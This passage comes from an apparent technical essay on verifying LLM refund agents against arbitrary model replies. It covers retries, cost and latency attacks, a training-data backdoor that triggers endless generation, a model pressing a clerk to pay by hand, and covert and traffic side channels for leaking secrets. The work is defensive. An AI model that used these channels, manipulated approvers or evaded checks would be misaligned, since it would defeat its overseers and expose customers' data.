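The agent program needs a branch for every outcome, and a safe default for any outcome its developer did not expect. One of Anthropic's sample handlers treats every unlisted stop reason like a complete reply. This may be fine for a chat program, but a refund agent should treat an unfamiliar reason as a failure. The possible reasons can change with the model. Claude 4.5 and later models can return a stop reason showing that a reply filled the context window, while earlier ones do so only if the developer turns the feature on. A company that switches to a newer model may need to recheck its error handling, even though the rest of the proof does not depend on the model.

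Developers can turn off automatic retries in Anthropic's Python library by setting max_retries to 0. If each attempt pays $40, this reduces the possible loss from one failed call from $120 to $40. The loss can still exceed $40 if the model uses the tool several times in one attempt. Developers also need to switch off retries in any other layer that repeats requests, such as a company's own gateway.

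Banning all retries would make harmless calls less reliable. SecPod's *Retry and Timeout Behaviour*, which documents a library for a security service, sorts requests by whether they are safe to repeat. It warns that repeating a timed-out request to create a job could create the job twice. For streamed replies from language models, Gloo advises against an automatic retry if the model has already requested or run a tool with side effects. After a timeout, however, the program may not know which tools have run, so it has to decide from the list of enabled tools and avoid retrying if any provider-run tool on that list could make a payment.

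A program can safely repeat a payment request if it gives each intended payment its own identifier, called an idempotency key. The program saves the key before the first attempt and includes it in every attempt. The payment service records the keys and pays at most once for each, even if a repeat asks for a different amount.

The program has to create the identifier itself. Anthropic assigns an ID to every request, but this ID arrives with the response, so a program that receives no response can't use it. Letting the model supply the identifier would not work either, because havoc allows the model to invent a new one for each payment, and the payment service would then treat every repeat as a new refund. With a provider-run tool, the developer can avoid this by attaching the identifier to the access token, which the payment service reads directly.

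The token can also carry a spending limit, so that the program can set aside enough money before the call and work out afterwards how much of it the tool used:

```
if spent + 40 ≤ 100
then
    spent := spent + 40
    token := new payment token, limited to 40 in total
    outcome := call_model(prompt, remote = payment_server, token)
    cancel token
    refunded := total paid with token
    spent := spent - (40 - refunded)
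```

The program cancels the token and then looks up the total, whether the call returned a value, failed or timed out. It must cancel the token first, because otherwise the provider could make another payment after the lookup. If the program can't confirm both steps, it leaves *spent* unchanged. Once it has settled the account, it can test any refund in the reply and pay it as before.

The invariant is *paid* ≤ *spent* ≤ 100, where *paid* includes refunds by both the program and the tool. Before the call, the program adds 40 to *spent*, and the test ensures that the sum is at most 100. During the call, *paid* can rise by at most 40, even with retries, because every attempt uses the same token. *spent* already includes this 40, so *paid* ≤ *spent* remains true. After the token is cancelled, *refunded* can no longer change. The last line then sets *spent* to its value before the reservation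 plus *refunded*. *paid* has also risen by *refunded*, so the invariant still holds.

Suppose the tool refunds $25 and the connection then breaks. The program cancels the token, finds that the service paid $25 of the $40 it held, and releases the other $15. If the tool paid nothing, the program releases all $40. The proof assumes that the payment service enforces the limit, stops all payments after it confirms the cancellation, and reports the correct total.

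To survive a restart, the program must save *spent* and the token to disk before the call. A restarted copy can then cancel the saved token and finish the calculation. The program should update *spent* and delete the saved token in one atomic step, because a crash between the two could make the restarted copy release the same money twice. It should also add its own refunds to *spent* before paying them, so that a crash can't leave a payment unrecorded.

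If the call never returns and nobody restarts the program, the $40 stays reserved. The company loses the use of that money, but it can't exceed its limit. To recover the unused part, an employee can stop the program, then cancel the token, look up the total and release the difference, in that same order.

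## Output size and response time

A successful model call can still cause harm if its reply is enormous, expensive or late. The abstract call can return text of any length, but most verifiers treat that text as using no memory, costing nothing and arriving at once.

### Replies too large to store

A string in Dafny can have any length, so the refund proof covers a reply of a trillion characters. A real computer might run out of memory while storing it. If the program then stops, the $100 limit still holds, because a stopped program makes no payments. The danger is that code that runs only when memory is short could break the limit.

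Suppose the model also writes a message to the customer, and the program stores a copy after it pays:

```
reply := call_model(prompt)
if reply is refund(a, message), where a ≥ 0 and spent + a ≤ 100
then
    spent := spent + a
    pay(a)
    copy := allocate(length of message)
    if copy is null
    then spent := spent - a
```

The last line erases the record of a payment that has already gone out. It would make sense if the program allocated the memory before paying. If the model returns a refund of $100 with a message too long to store, *spent* returns to 0 and the next reply can trigger another $100 refund.

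A verifier that assumes allocation always succeeds treats the last line as unreachable. CBMC used to make this assumption by default. CBMC's *How does malloc work?* explains that *malloc*, the C function that allocates memory, never fails or runs out of memory in that model. Version 6.0 changed the default so that *malloc* may return a null pointer, which signals failure, according to Debian's *CBMC(1)* manual page. One option restores the old behaviour. Verifiers differ on this point. A message on the Frama-C-discuss mailing list describes Eva, another analyser for C, as letting *malloc* fail by default.

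With the new default, the proof correctly fails at the last line. But CBMC doesn't track how much memory the program has used. It lets an allocation fail arbitrarily, which is enough to check the error handling but not to prove that the program stays within a memory limit.

To prove a memory limit, the verifier needs a variable that tracks memory in use, and the program has to reject oversized replies. If the program keeps the last 20 replies and stops reading any reply at one megabyte, the stored replies and the one being read take up at most 21 megabytes. Without the size check, havoc can always return a reply that exceeds the limit.

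### Checking only short replies

Some tools, such as bounded checkers, try every reply up to some length *k* and ignore longer ones. This makes the search finite but misses real behaviours that only longer replies cause.

Suppose the refund agent's parser stores the amount in a 32-bit variable that wraps round to 0 at 4,294,967,296, but sends the original digits to the payment service. The 18-character reply refund(4294967297) then passes the budget test as a refund of $1, and the program requests more than $4 billion. A checker that tries every reply of up to 17 characters misses this error because it covers amounts of at most nine digits. Havoc over all strings would include the reply, but the verifier must also represent the wrapping correctly to detect the error.

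CBMC is a bounded checker. According to its manual page, it shows only that an assertion can't fail "within a given number of loop iterations". Since version 6.0, it also checks by default whether any loop could continue past the bound. If the parser reads one character per iteration, this check fails at a bound of 17, so the developer can see that the search was incomplete. A developer who turns the check off may see a successful result that doesn't cover longer replies.

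A bound is harmless if the program enforces it. If the agent rejects every reply longer than 17 characters before parsing it, all longer replies lead to the same result, which is no payment.

The number of turns can also have a bound. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes a search for violations in sessions of up to about 100 tool requests. The search does not cover longer sessions, so a check during the run handles those. A bound is hard to avoid when a tool explores sequences one by one. With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences of eight requests. The refund proof needs no bound on the number of turns, because induction covers a session of any length.

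### The cost of sending the history again

An agent program usually sends the whole conversation with every model call. Suppose each of *m* turns adds *n* tokens that the program sends again on every later turn. It sends the tokens from the first turn another *m* − 1 times, those from the second turn another *m* − 2 times, and so on. The repeated input is

*n* · [(*m* − 1) + (*m* − 2) + … + 1] = *n* · *m*(*m* − 1)/2 tokens.

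With *n* = 2,000 and *m* = 50, this comes to 2,450,000 tokens, although the turns contain only 100,000. Doubling the turns to 100 roughly quadruples the total, to 9,900,000. Standing instructions of 10,000 tokens would add another 500,000 over 50 turns.

Many providers charge less for input they have recently processed and cached. If repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, the 2,450,000 tokens cost as much as 245,000 new ones. The discount lowers the bill, but the bill still grows quadratically with the number of turns.

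Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this accumulation in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, using a coding agent that carried its full history forward unchanged. They ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, mostly because of repeated input. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even though it had the lowest price per token.

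The cost was also hard to predict. On average, the most expensive of the four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Bai and colleagues also asked the models to forecast their own usage. The forecasts correlated only weakly or moderately with actual usage, at best 0.39, and tended to be too low. A program that relied on such a forecast to stay within budget would fail under havoc anyway, because the forecast could be zero.

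If a proof tracks cost in a variable *bill* and the abstract call leaves *bill* unchanged, a verifier can prove that fifty model calls cost nothing. To be sound, the abstract call must raise *bill* by at least as much as any real call could.

### An approval that expires

Time needs the same treatment. Suppose a manager approves a refund, the approval is valid for 60 seconds, and the program asks the model to write a message to the customer before it pays:

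```
wait until the manager approves a refund of a
approved_at := now
message := call_model(prompt)
pay(a)
```

If the call takes 90 seconds, the program misses the requirement "paid within 60 seconds of approval" by 30 seconds. It still meets the requirement "approved before paid", which concerns only the order of the two events.

The arbitrary-return abstraction leaves everything except the returned value unchanged, including the clock. If no other step in the proof advances the clock either, the verifier concludes that the payment takes place zero seconds after the approval, so it proves the 60-second requirement although the real program violates it. To correct this, let *t* be the time and let each call advance it by an arbitrary amount *d*:

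(*s*, *w*, *t*) → (*v*, *s*, *w*, *t* + *d*), for every *v* in *T* and every *d* ≥ 0

The proof of "approved before paid" still succeeds. The proof of the 60-second requirement now fails, as it should, because *d* can be 90.

The program can fix this by checking the time again after the call:

```
if now - approved_at ≤ 60
then pay(a)
else ask for a new approval
```

This works for every value of *d*, so the proof doesn't depend on how fast the model is. It does assume the payment takes no time. If the payment service takes two seconds, a check that passes at 59 seconds leads to a payment at 61. The safest solution is to send the expiry time with the payment and have the service reject the payment after that time. The program could instead stop at 55 seconds, but this relies on the payment never taking more than five seconds.

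The clock also has to be reliable. If the computer corrects its clock by moving it back 40 seconds during a 90-second call, the call appears to have taken only 50 seconds and the check succeeds. Most operating systems offer a monotonic clock, which never moves backwards, for measuring intervals.

The recheck prevents late payments, but it can't ensure that every approved refund goes out on time. For that, the developer would need either a guaranteed maximum response time or a fallback, such as sending a standard message if the model hasn't replied after 50 seconds.

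### How much outsiders can slow a model down

A model's response time depends partly on the text it reads, and outsiders write some of that text. If a proof assumes *d* ≤ 20, the assumption may therefore fail even if a developer has timed 10,000 calls and none took longer than 20 seconds. Several research groups have measured how much hostile text can lengthen a model's work without changing the result.

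Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *OTora*, tested agents that shop, handle email and operate a computer. They timed whole tasks, each of which can involve several model calls. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, counted reasoning tokens, the often hidden text that a model generates before its answer. They tested nine models on questions about supplied documents, as well as three coding agents. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied six models that used a hostile tool server in a simulated environment. These are some of their larger effects:

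| Study | System and task | Normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Shopping agent with Llama-3.1-70B | 30 seconds | 325 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Shopping agent with GPT-OSS-120B | 28 seconds | 310 seconds |
| Kumar and colleagues | o1, questions about short passages | 160 reasoning tokens | 7,440 reasoning tokens |
| Kumar and colleagues | OpenCode with Kimi K2.6, programming | 722 reasoning tokens | 9,175 reasoning tokens |
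| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral Large, tasks with one tool | 87 output tokens | 57,255 output tokens |

The answers stayed mostly correct under attack. The two shopping agents were right about 96% of the time, slightly more often than without the attack. In the programming tests, all the code passed its unit tests. On document questions, accuracy changed by at most ten percentage points for every combination of model and dataset except one, where Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66%. A check on the returned value would therefore miss most of these attacks. For example, a task that normally fits within a 60-second approval could take more than five minutes and still produce the correct refund.

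The size of the effect varies greatly with the model and the test. Under attack, Claude Code used at most 2.8 times as many reasoning tokens, compared with 12.7 times for OpenCode. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the ReasoningBomb attack produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1 in their own setting, usage rose only from about 920 to 1,100 tokens. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports replies up to 26.1 times as long on a set of mathematics problems. These results show that large slowdowns are possible, but none is an upper limit that a proof could use.

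Newer models aren't necessarily safer. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, Claude 3.7 used about 1,700 reasoning tokens under attack, and the much newer Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900. Long delays can also occur without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, notes that reasoning models may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a problem as simple as 2 + 3.

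The model's training may also be the cause. The latency survey describes an experiment in which researchers altered less than 1% of the training data so that a trigger made the model generate text endlessly. The trigger worked every time, and safety training didn't remove it. The $100 proof holds for such a model, but a proof that assumes *d* ≤ 20 doesn't.

Even a call that contains no hostile text can be slow, because providers run many customers' requests on the same machines. When Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary workload alongside the attacked agent, the workload's speed fell by about half on average, and from 5,093 to 1,738 tokens per second in the worst case.

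### What limits can guarantee

A token limit caps the length of one reply, but an agent can make many calls. Zhou and colleagues allowed at most 16,384 output tokens per call, yet the attacked agents averaged between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query. Six tool calls at the maximum length allow 98,304 tokens. To limit the total, the program must also limit the number of calls or keep a running count of tokens.

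A token limit also doesn't set a deadline. At 50 tokens per second, a reply of 16,384 tokens takes about five and a half minutes, and the call may wait in a queue first. If reasoning counts towards the limit, it can use all the tokens before the answer begins. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may then pay for an incomplete or empty reply.

With streaming, the program can count characters as they arrive and close the connection if there are too many. This protects the program's memory, but it can't limit hidden reasoning, because the program doesn't receive that text. To enforce a deadline, the program also needs a timer that runs even when nothing is arriving. Closing the connection doesn't undo actions that provider-run tools have already taken, and the provider may still charge for tokens already generated.

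An operating system's memory quota stops one program from using up the memory that others need. It also makes the program's own allocations more likely to fail, so the proof must cover a failure wherever the program allocates memory. In languages such as Python, that includes ordinary operations like joining two strings. The operating system may also kill the program, so the agent should save *spent* before each payment.

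To enforce a spending cap, the program has to check it before each call. Suppose the cap is $10, input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15 per million. A call with 100,000 input tokens and at most 16,000 output tokens can cost up to

$0.30 + $0.24 = $0.54.

The program makes the call only if *bill* + 0.54 ≤ 10, and then adds the actual cost to *bill*. If the library may retry twice, the program must allow for three charges, or $1.62. Provider-run tools make the calculation harder, because their results add to the input during the call and some tools have their own fees. If the maximum cost used for each call is correct, *bill* never exceeds $10, by induction. The spending limit in Anthropic's Agent SDK gives a weaker guarantee, because the SDK checks it only after a response arrives.

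Caps limit the loss but don't stop the attack. When Zhou and colleagues capped tokens or tool calls per session, most attacks still succeeded by using as much of the allowance as they could. If all customers share the $10, one hostile web page can use it up for everyone. A separate cap for each customer would contain the damage.

Choosing a good limit is also difficult. Li and colleagues point out that tight limits cut off legitimate long tasks, while loose ones allow slow attacks that stay below the threshold. The choice affects how useful the agent is but not whether the cap holds, since a program that stops too early still spends less than $10.

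### Properties that need no clock or cost

Many safety properties, such as the $100 total, "approved before paid", and a rule that the agent never deletes a customer's account, depend only on which events occur, with what arguments and in what order, and not on size, time or cost. The properties that Moon and Varshney prove for PocketFlow are of this kind, and their formal model has no explicit clock, memory use or price. A slow or expensive call can't break such a property by itself, as long as the program's own code doesn't act differently because of the delay or cost.

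That proviso is easy to overlook. Suppose the company changes the limit to $100 per day, and the program resets *spent* when the date changes:

```
repeat
    if today ≠ day
    then
        day := today
        spent := 0
    reply := call_model(prompt)
    (test the reply, pay, and update spent as before)
```

On Monday at 23:59, *spent* is 0 and the program calls the model. The reply, refund(100), arrives on Tuesday at 00:01, and the program pays it. At the start of the next round, the program detects the new date and resets *spent* to 0, so it can pay another $100, bringing Tuesday's total to $200. If the clock in the proof can't advance during a call, the verifier misses this error. Moving the date check to just after the call removes most of the risk, but midnight can still fall between the check and the payment. The payment service can close this gap by enforcing the daily limit with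 its own clock.

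## Readers who receive something other than the return value

The refund agent is rarely the only reader of the model's text. Some readers see text that the program hasn't checked, for example when words appear on a screen while the model is still writing. Others see only encrypted traffic and infer something from its timing and size. In both cases information leaves the call by a route other than the return value, so the arbitrary-return abstraction doesn't cover it.

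A person or program may also receive the checked reply and then act in a way the proof doesn't cover. The abstraction is sound in this case, because it includes every reply this reader could receive. The proof's description of the outside world is at fault, because it omits the reader.

### Copies that skip the checks

Suppose the company shows the model's reply on a clerk's screen as it arrives, and the clerk can make payments by hand. The program has already paid $60, and the model writes refund(80). The clerk takes this for a final decision and pays $80. A moment later the call returns, and the program correctly rejects the reply because the total would be $140, but the company has already paid that amount.

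As with a provider-run payment tool, the money leaves during the call, before the program can test anything.

The beginning of a reply can also mean something different from the whole. For example, "Refund the customer $80" might continue with "if the courier confirms the loss". If the connection breaks before the condition arrives, the program receives a failure and pays nothing, but the clerk has what looks like a complete instruction.

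Logs can cause the same trouble. Many programs write each reply to a log before they parse it. Suppose a nightly program searches the log for lines of the form "APPROVED refund(*a*)" and pays any that have no matching payment. The model returns some ordinary text, a line break, and then "APPROVED refund(500)". The refund agent rejects the reply as malformed, but the nightly program treats the last line as a genuine entry and pays $500. Havoc includes this reply, but the verifier can find the error only if the proof also covers the log and the nightly program.

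Some copies contain text that the agent program never receives and so can't check. A provider may store the conversation where employees can open it, or send the model's written reasoning to a monitoring tool but only the answer to the program.

Reading a copy of the model's reasoning can be enough to break a confidentiality rule, whereas the payment limit can't be broken unless someone acts on the copy. If the reasoning mentions Maria Lopez's medical history and an outside contractor can open the copy, the company has disclosed her history even if the reply is refund(0).

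For streamed text, the simplest repair is to hold it back until the program has checked it:

```
text := ""
while the stream continues
    add the next piece to text
if the stream ended normally and text is refund(a),
   where a is a whole number, a ≥ 0, and spent + a ≤ 100
then
    spent := spent + a
    show the clerk "Pay a"
```

The clerk has to wait for the whole reply, but now sees only amounts that the program has already added to *spent*. The limit holds if the clerk pays each displayed amount at most once and pays nothing else.

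### People who act on a checked reply

That last assumption is about the clerk, and the model can influence the clerk. Suppose the model returns a short message with each refund, and the program displays both. The model returns a refund of $0 with the message "The system is down. Please pay this customer $50 by hand." The amount passes the test, the message is valid text, and the clerk pays $50.

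The proof can treat the clerk as arbitrary too, by assuming that after reading any text, the clerk may make any payment the clerk's account allows, at any time. The company can split the budget, as it did for the remote payment tool. If the payment service limits the clerk to $30 and the program limits itself to $70, the total stays within $100 whatever the clerk reads.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes this problem in CaMeL, a system that controls which data an agent may pass to its tools. In its example, a PDF contains an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. CaMeL can block the agent from doing so, but the agent's summary may repeat the instruction to a person, who then follows it. The paper recommends scanning replies with a language model trained to detect contradictions and malicious phrasing, and cites accuracy above 90% on a benchmark.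 Scanning may stop many bad messages, but a havoc proof must also allow for the ones the scanner misses.

A developer may prefer to assume that a human approver rejects bad requests. If the approver reads the model's explanation, this assumption depends on the model. It holds for every possible text only if the approver rejects every bad request regardless of the explanation, even the most persuasive false one anyone could write. A company might find that its approver catches 99 of 100 bad requests from the current model, but the next model may write better explanations. The company would have to test the approver again with every new model, and so would lose a main advantage of havoc.

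It helps to show the approver only facts from the company's own records, together with the amount requested. The model then can't argue its case, but it still controls how often the approver has to decide. If an approver wrongly accepts one bad request in 100, independently each time, the chance of accepting at least one of 100 bad requests is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that asking people to confirm actions can lead to "confirmation fatigue" and expose them to social engineering. Metere says the method doesn't cover cases where someone has forced or tricked an operator into approving a request.

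### How a permitted reply can reveal a secret

Confidentiality is harder to prove than a payment limit, even if nobody receives a copy or watches the traffic. Let *h* be a secret bit that is 1 if the company is investigating Maria Lopez for fraud and 0 otherwise. The model can read *h*, and an outsider can read the model's reply, which must be 0 or 1.

| Secret *h* | What the abstract call may return | What one real call returns |
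|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

In the abstract system, both replies are possible whatever the secret *h* is, so the reply reveals nothing about it. The real call returns only values that the abstract call allows, but its reply reveals *h* completely. The statement "the possible replies do not depend on the secret" therefore holds for the abstract system but not for the real one.

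Clarkson and Schneider use a similar example, a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, to explain what goes wrong. A safety property concerns one run at a time, so it still holds if the real system has only some of the abstract system's runs. Secrecy is a hyperproperty, which concerns the whole set of runs. Formally, a property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the system's set of runs is one of those sets, so removing some runs can make the system stop satisfying it.

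Security researchers call this the "refinement paradox". *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* describes an insider, or "mole", who leaks secrets through an agreed code of actions. The mole can exploit any choice that the specification leaves open, and havoc leaves the reply completely open. A model could tell an accomplice that *h* is 1 by refunding $31 instead of $30. Both refunds are within the budget, and the $100 proof covers both.

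The distinction affects what a verifier can guarantee about data theft. Moon and Varshney want to prevent, among other failures, the theft of a model's context, the text it is working with. A rule against sending anything to an unapproved address is a safety property, so their method can handle it, but not a requirement that approved recipients learn nothing about *h*, because their policies apply to each step of a run separately and don't compare runs.

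Some secrecy properties carry over from the abstract system to the real one. Observational determinism requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. A violation consists of two runs, so removing runs can't create one. If the abstract system satisfies this property, the real system does too, provided that matching states look the same to the outsider.

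Generalized noninterference can hold when the call is modeled as an arbitrary return value but fail in the real system. For any two runs, the property requires a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other, and the real system may lack that third run.

To prove observational determinism, a verifier can run two copies of the program with different secrets and compare what they show the outsider. Each copy gets its own havocked reply. If the program always shows the customer "We have received your request", the outputs match for every pair of replies and the proof succeeds. If the program instead reports "approved" or "refused", the outputs can differ and the proof fails, as it should, because the model might base its decision on *h*.

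The proof, then, succeeds only if nothing the outsider sees depends on the model's reply. But the definition that Clarkson and Schneider use allows a program to leak information by whether it stops. A program that hangs only when *h* is 1 could meet the definition, although a patient outsider would learn the secret.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted service so that it can't pass its customer's data to anyone else. He noted that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike bad work, which shows up in the service's incorrect outputs. The refund agent corresponds to the customer and the language model to the service.

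Lampson divided leaks into three categories, all of which exist for a model call. Storage channels are places where the service can write and someone else can read, such as a stored conversation. Legitimate channels have another purpose but also carry information, and Lampson's example is the bill. A model could write 100 tokens if *h* is 0 and 200 if it is 1, and anyone who saw the itemized bill could learn the secret. Covert channels, such as the service's effect on the speed of the computer, were never meant for communication.

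Lampson's account requires a confined service to have no memory between calls. The $100 proof holds without this rule because it covers every sequence of replies, but confidentiality depends on the rule. A model with memory could read *h* while handling one customer's request and reveal it to another customer later, when *h* is no longer in the prompt.

Any untrusted program that the service calls must also be confined. Lampson's masking rule requires the caller to determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The operating system must enforce this rule, for instance by slowing the service down. Where enforcement would take too many resources, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the channels can carry.

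### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak* that an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. Many providers stream replies one token at a time, so the size of each packet reveals the length of its token. If everything else in a packet takes up 200 bytes, packets of 204, 205 and 203 bytes contain tokens of 4, 5 and 3 characters. An internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can record these sizes.

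McDonald and Bar Or tested whether the sizes and timings of encrypted traffic reveal the topic of a conversation. They sent 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 commercial models, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from this traffic and tested them on versions of the question left out of training.

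Sensitive topics are rare in practice, so the study estimated how the attack would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. With no false alarms, an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations for 17 of the 28 models, and half for eight models. These estimates extrapolate from a smaller test, and real traffic is more varied. However, an observer could also collect more training data, which improved the attack.

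They also tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. The scores measure how well the classifier finds the topic while avoiding false alarms, and 100% is perfect:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending five or more tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models tested. Adding fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the tests, while some other providers declined or never answered. McDonald and Bar Or thought random padding probably made the attack impractical with the methods of the time.

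*NetEcho* (2025) reached the more pessimistic conclusion that the defences in seven mainstream deployments were ineffective. Its attack uses a language model to reconstruct both prompts and replies from encrypted traffic, with an average success rate of 95%.

Traffic can also reveal what kind of work an agent is doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. From packet sizes, directions and times, they identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to with 76.7% accuracy, compared with one in six by guessing. They also recorded 2,838 runs by teams of agents and identified which of ten types of task each team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. They could still detect the task from the traffic of a single agent.

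The setting favours the attacker, who knows all the possible categories and has labelled examples of each. A real-world attacker may do worse. But a secrecy proof needs an upper limit on what any observer could infer, and a classifier's score doesn't provide one.

Although this doesn't affect the $100 limit, it matters to a company that promises to keep its customers' requests private, since an observer might learn to recognise the traffic from, say, a refund for a pregnancy test.

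### Timing and prompt caches

Providers often store the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text, so the second reply begins sooner. If customers share this cache, an attacker can guess the start of someone's prompt, send it, and time how long the reply takes to begin. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

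Suppose the refund agent's prompt consists of standing instructions followed by the customer's name. An attacker who knows the instructions could add "Maria Lopez" to them and find out whether she has recently asked for a refund, provided that the cache distinguishes prompts that finely. The model does not contribute to this leak, because the information comes from the prompt.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, and another sent prompts with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for the second account's prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

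A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no sharing between accounts that contacted OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly. But sharing reappeared at all three when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. By default, OpenRouter used its own credentials, so each provider treated all OpenRouter users as one customer.

At Fireworks, replies began after 0.386 seconds on average if another user had sent a similar prompt, and after 0.428 seconds otherwise. At Groq, an attacker didn't need to time replies, because the response included the number of cached tokens. The test prompts hit another user's cache every time at Groq, but only 4.8% of the time at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider credentials. Fahey used random letters and didn't try to recover anyone's real prompts, but the result shows that a program's confidentiality can depend on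 a gateway setting that isn't in its code.

*Mirage* (2026) calls it unsafe to delay the first token of every streamed reply to hide the difference. If the model keeps generating during the delay, the later tokens pile up and arrive in a burst, which reveals the delay. Mirage therefore records when each piece of the reply was ready.

The order of replies can also leak information. If an attacker sends several guesses at once, the server may first answer the one that matches the cache. Mirage holds the replies to such a group until no more arrive for a short time, then releases them. It does this only for traffic that looks like an attack. An attacker can avoid the grouping by spacing out the guesses, but then loses the information in the order of the replies.

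### Fixed sizes and fixed times

Lampson's masking rule suggests a stricter defence, in which the program sets the size and time of every message before it calls the model. The refund agent could wait for the complete reply, pad it to 4,000 bytes and send it exactly 60 seconds after the customer's request. A network observer then sees the same packet sizes and timing whatever the model wrote.

The program must also handle replies that are too long or too late. If it sends a reply after 70 seconds, the observer learns that the call was slow. It could instead send a standard apology after 60 seconds, padded to the same size. The observer learns nothing from this, although the customer still learns that something went wrong.

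This protects only the connection between the program and the customer. The packets that the provider sends to the program have their own sizes and times, and the program can't pad them. The company can ask the provider for the whole reply at once, which hides the lengths of individual tokens but not the total length or the time taken. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work that estimated the number of tokens in a translation from the response time, then used that number to infer the language. The company needs the provider's help to hide these totals.

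### Labels on every copy

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent system that labels each piece of data and checks the labels before a tool runs. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a reply based on both. FIDES assumes that everything in the prompt may have influenced the reply. This fits with havoc, which also makes no assumption about what the reply depends on.

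The refund agent should give the same label to the reply, the log entry, the reasoning and the stored conversation. Suppose its prompt contains a customer file that the support and accounts departments may read, and a fraud report that accounts and legal may read. Only accounts may then read any of the four outputs. If the model keeps hidden state between calls, the label must also reflect everything the model received in earlier calls.

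FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying secrets directly into public places but not from leaking them through its choice of actions. An agent that isn't allowed to put *h* in an email could still call one tool when *h* is 0 and another when it is 1. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because a stronger guarantee would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. The refund agent, for example, couldn't pay a customer after reading that customer's file.

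Their model also leaves out timing and packet length, and it assumes that adversaries can't directly observe the language model's prompts and replies, so the guarantee doesn't cover the traffic attacks.

Tallam and Miller describe similar gaps in CaMeL. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the site's access log reveals the number. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit. They suggest capping loops that depend on secrets, combining repeated requests into one, and making successful and failed operations follow the same steps and take the same time.

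According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both FIDES and CaMeL trust the model that plans the agent's actions. They defend mainly against hostile instructions in the data that tools return. Havoc does not assume that the model is trustworthy, so a confidentiality proof based on it must assume that the model uses every channel left open.

FIDES can also let a separate model answer a yes-or-no question about hidden data. Each answer carries at most one bit, and a policy may allow the release of that much. But twenty answers can single out one customer among 2²⁰, or about a million, so the policy would need a running total of the bits released, for the same reason the refund agent needs a running total.

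### Counting the bits in a tool request

Metere calculates a limit on what a model can leak through each tool request. Let *D* be the set of capabilities that an agent has declared, such as reading files or sending data over the network. The runtime reduces each request to one of these capabilities or a refusal, so there are |*D*| + 1 possible outcomes. A choice among *N* outcomes carries at most log₂ *N* bits, and processing the result further can't add information. The limit is therefore

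log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits per request.

With ten capabilities, this is about 3.5 bits. The calculation is correct for a reader who sees only which capability the agent used or that the runtime refused. But tools also need arguments, and these often reach the reader too. The refund agent has one capability, so Metere's limit is one bit per request. A customer who sees the amount and the time of the reply can learn much more:

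| What the reader can distinguish | Outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A refund or a refusal | 2 | 1 |
| A refusal, or a refund of any whole amount from $0 to $100 | 102 | 6.7 |
| The same, and in which of 60 seconds the answer arrives | 6,120 | 12.6 |

An email tool can leak far more, since a message of 1,000 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, can carry 6,000 bits in a single request that uses a single capability. Metere presents the limit as a bound on "what an adversarially-prompted LLM can leak per envelope", where an envelope is a tool request together with its arguments and the model's stated reasoning. For the limit to be such a bound, the count has to include everything in the envelope that a reader can see.

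The limit also applies to each request separately, so the total grows with the number of requests. And it doesn't cover ordinary messages to the user, which use no capability. Metere acknowledges this gap and relies on a separate scanner to find sensitive data in such messages.

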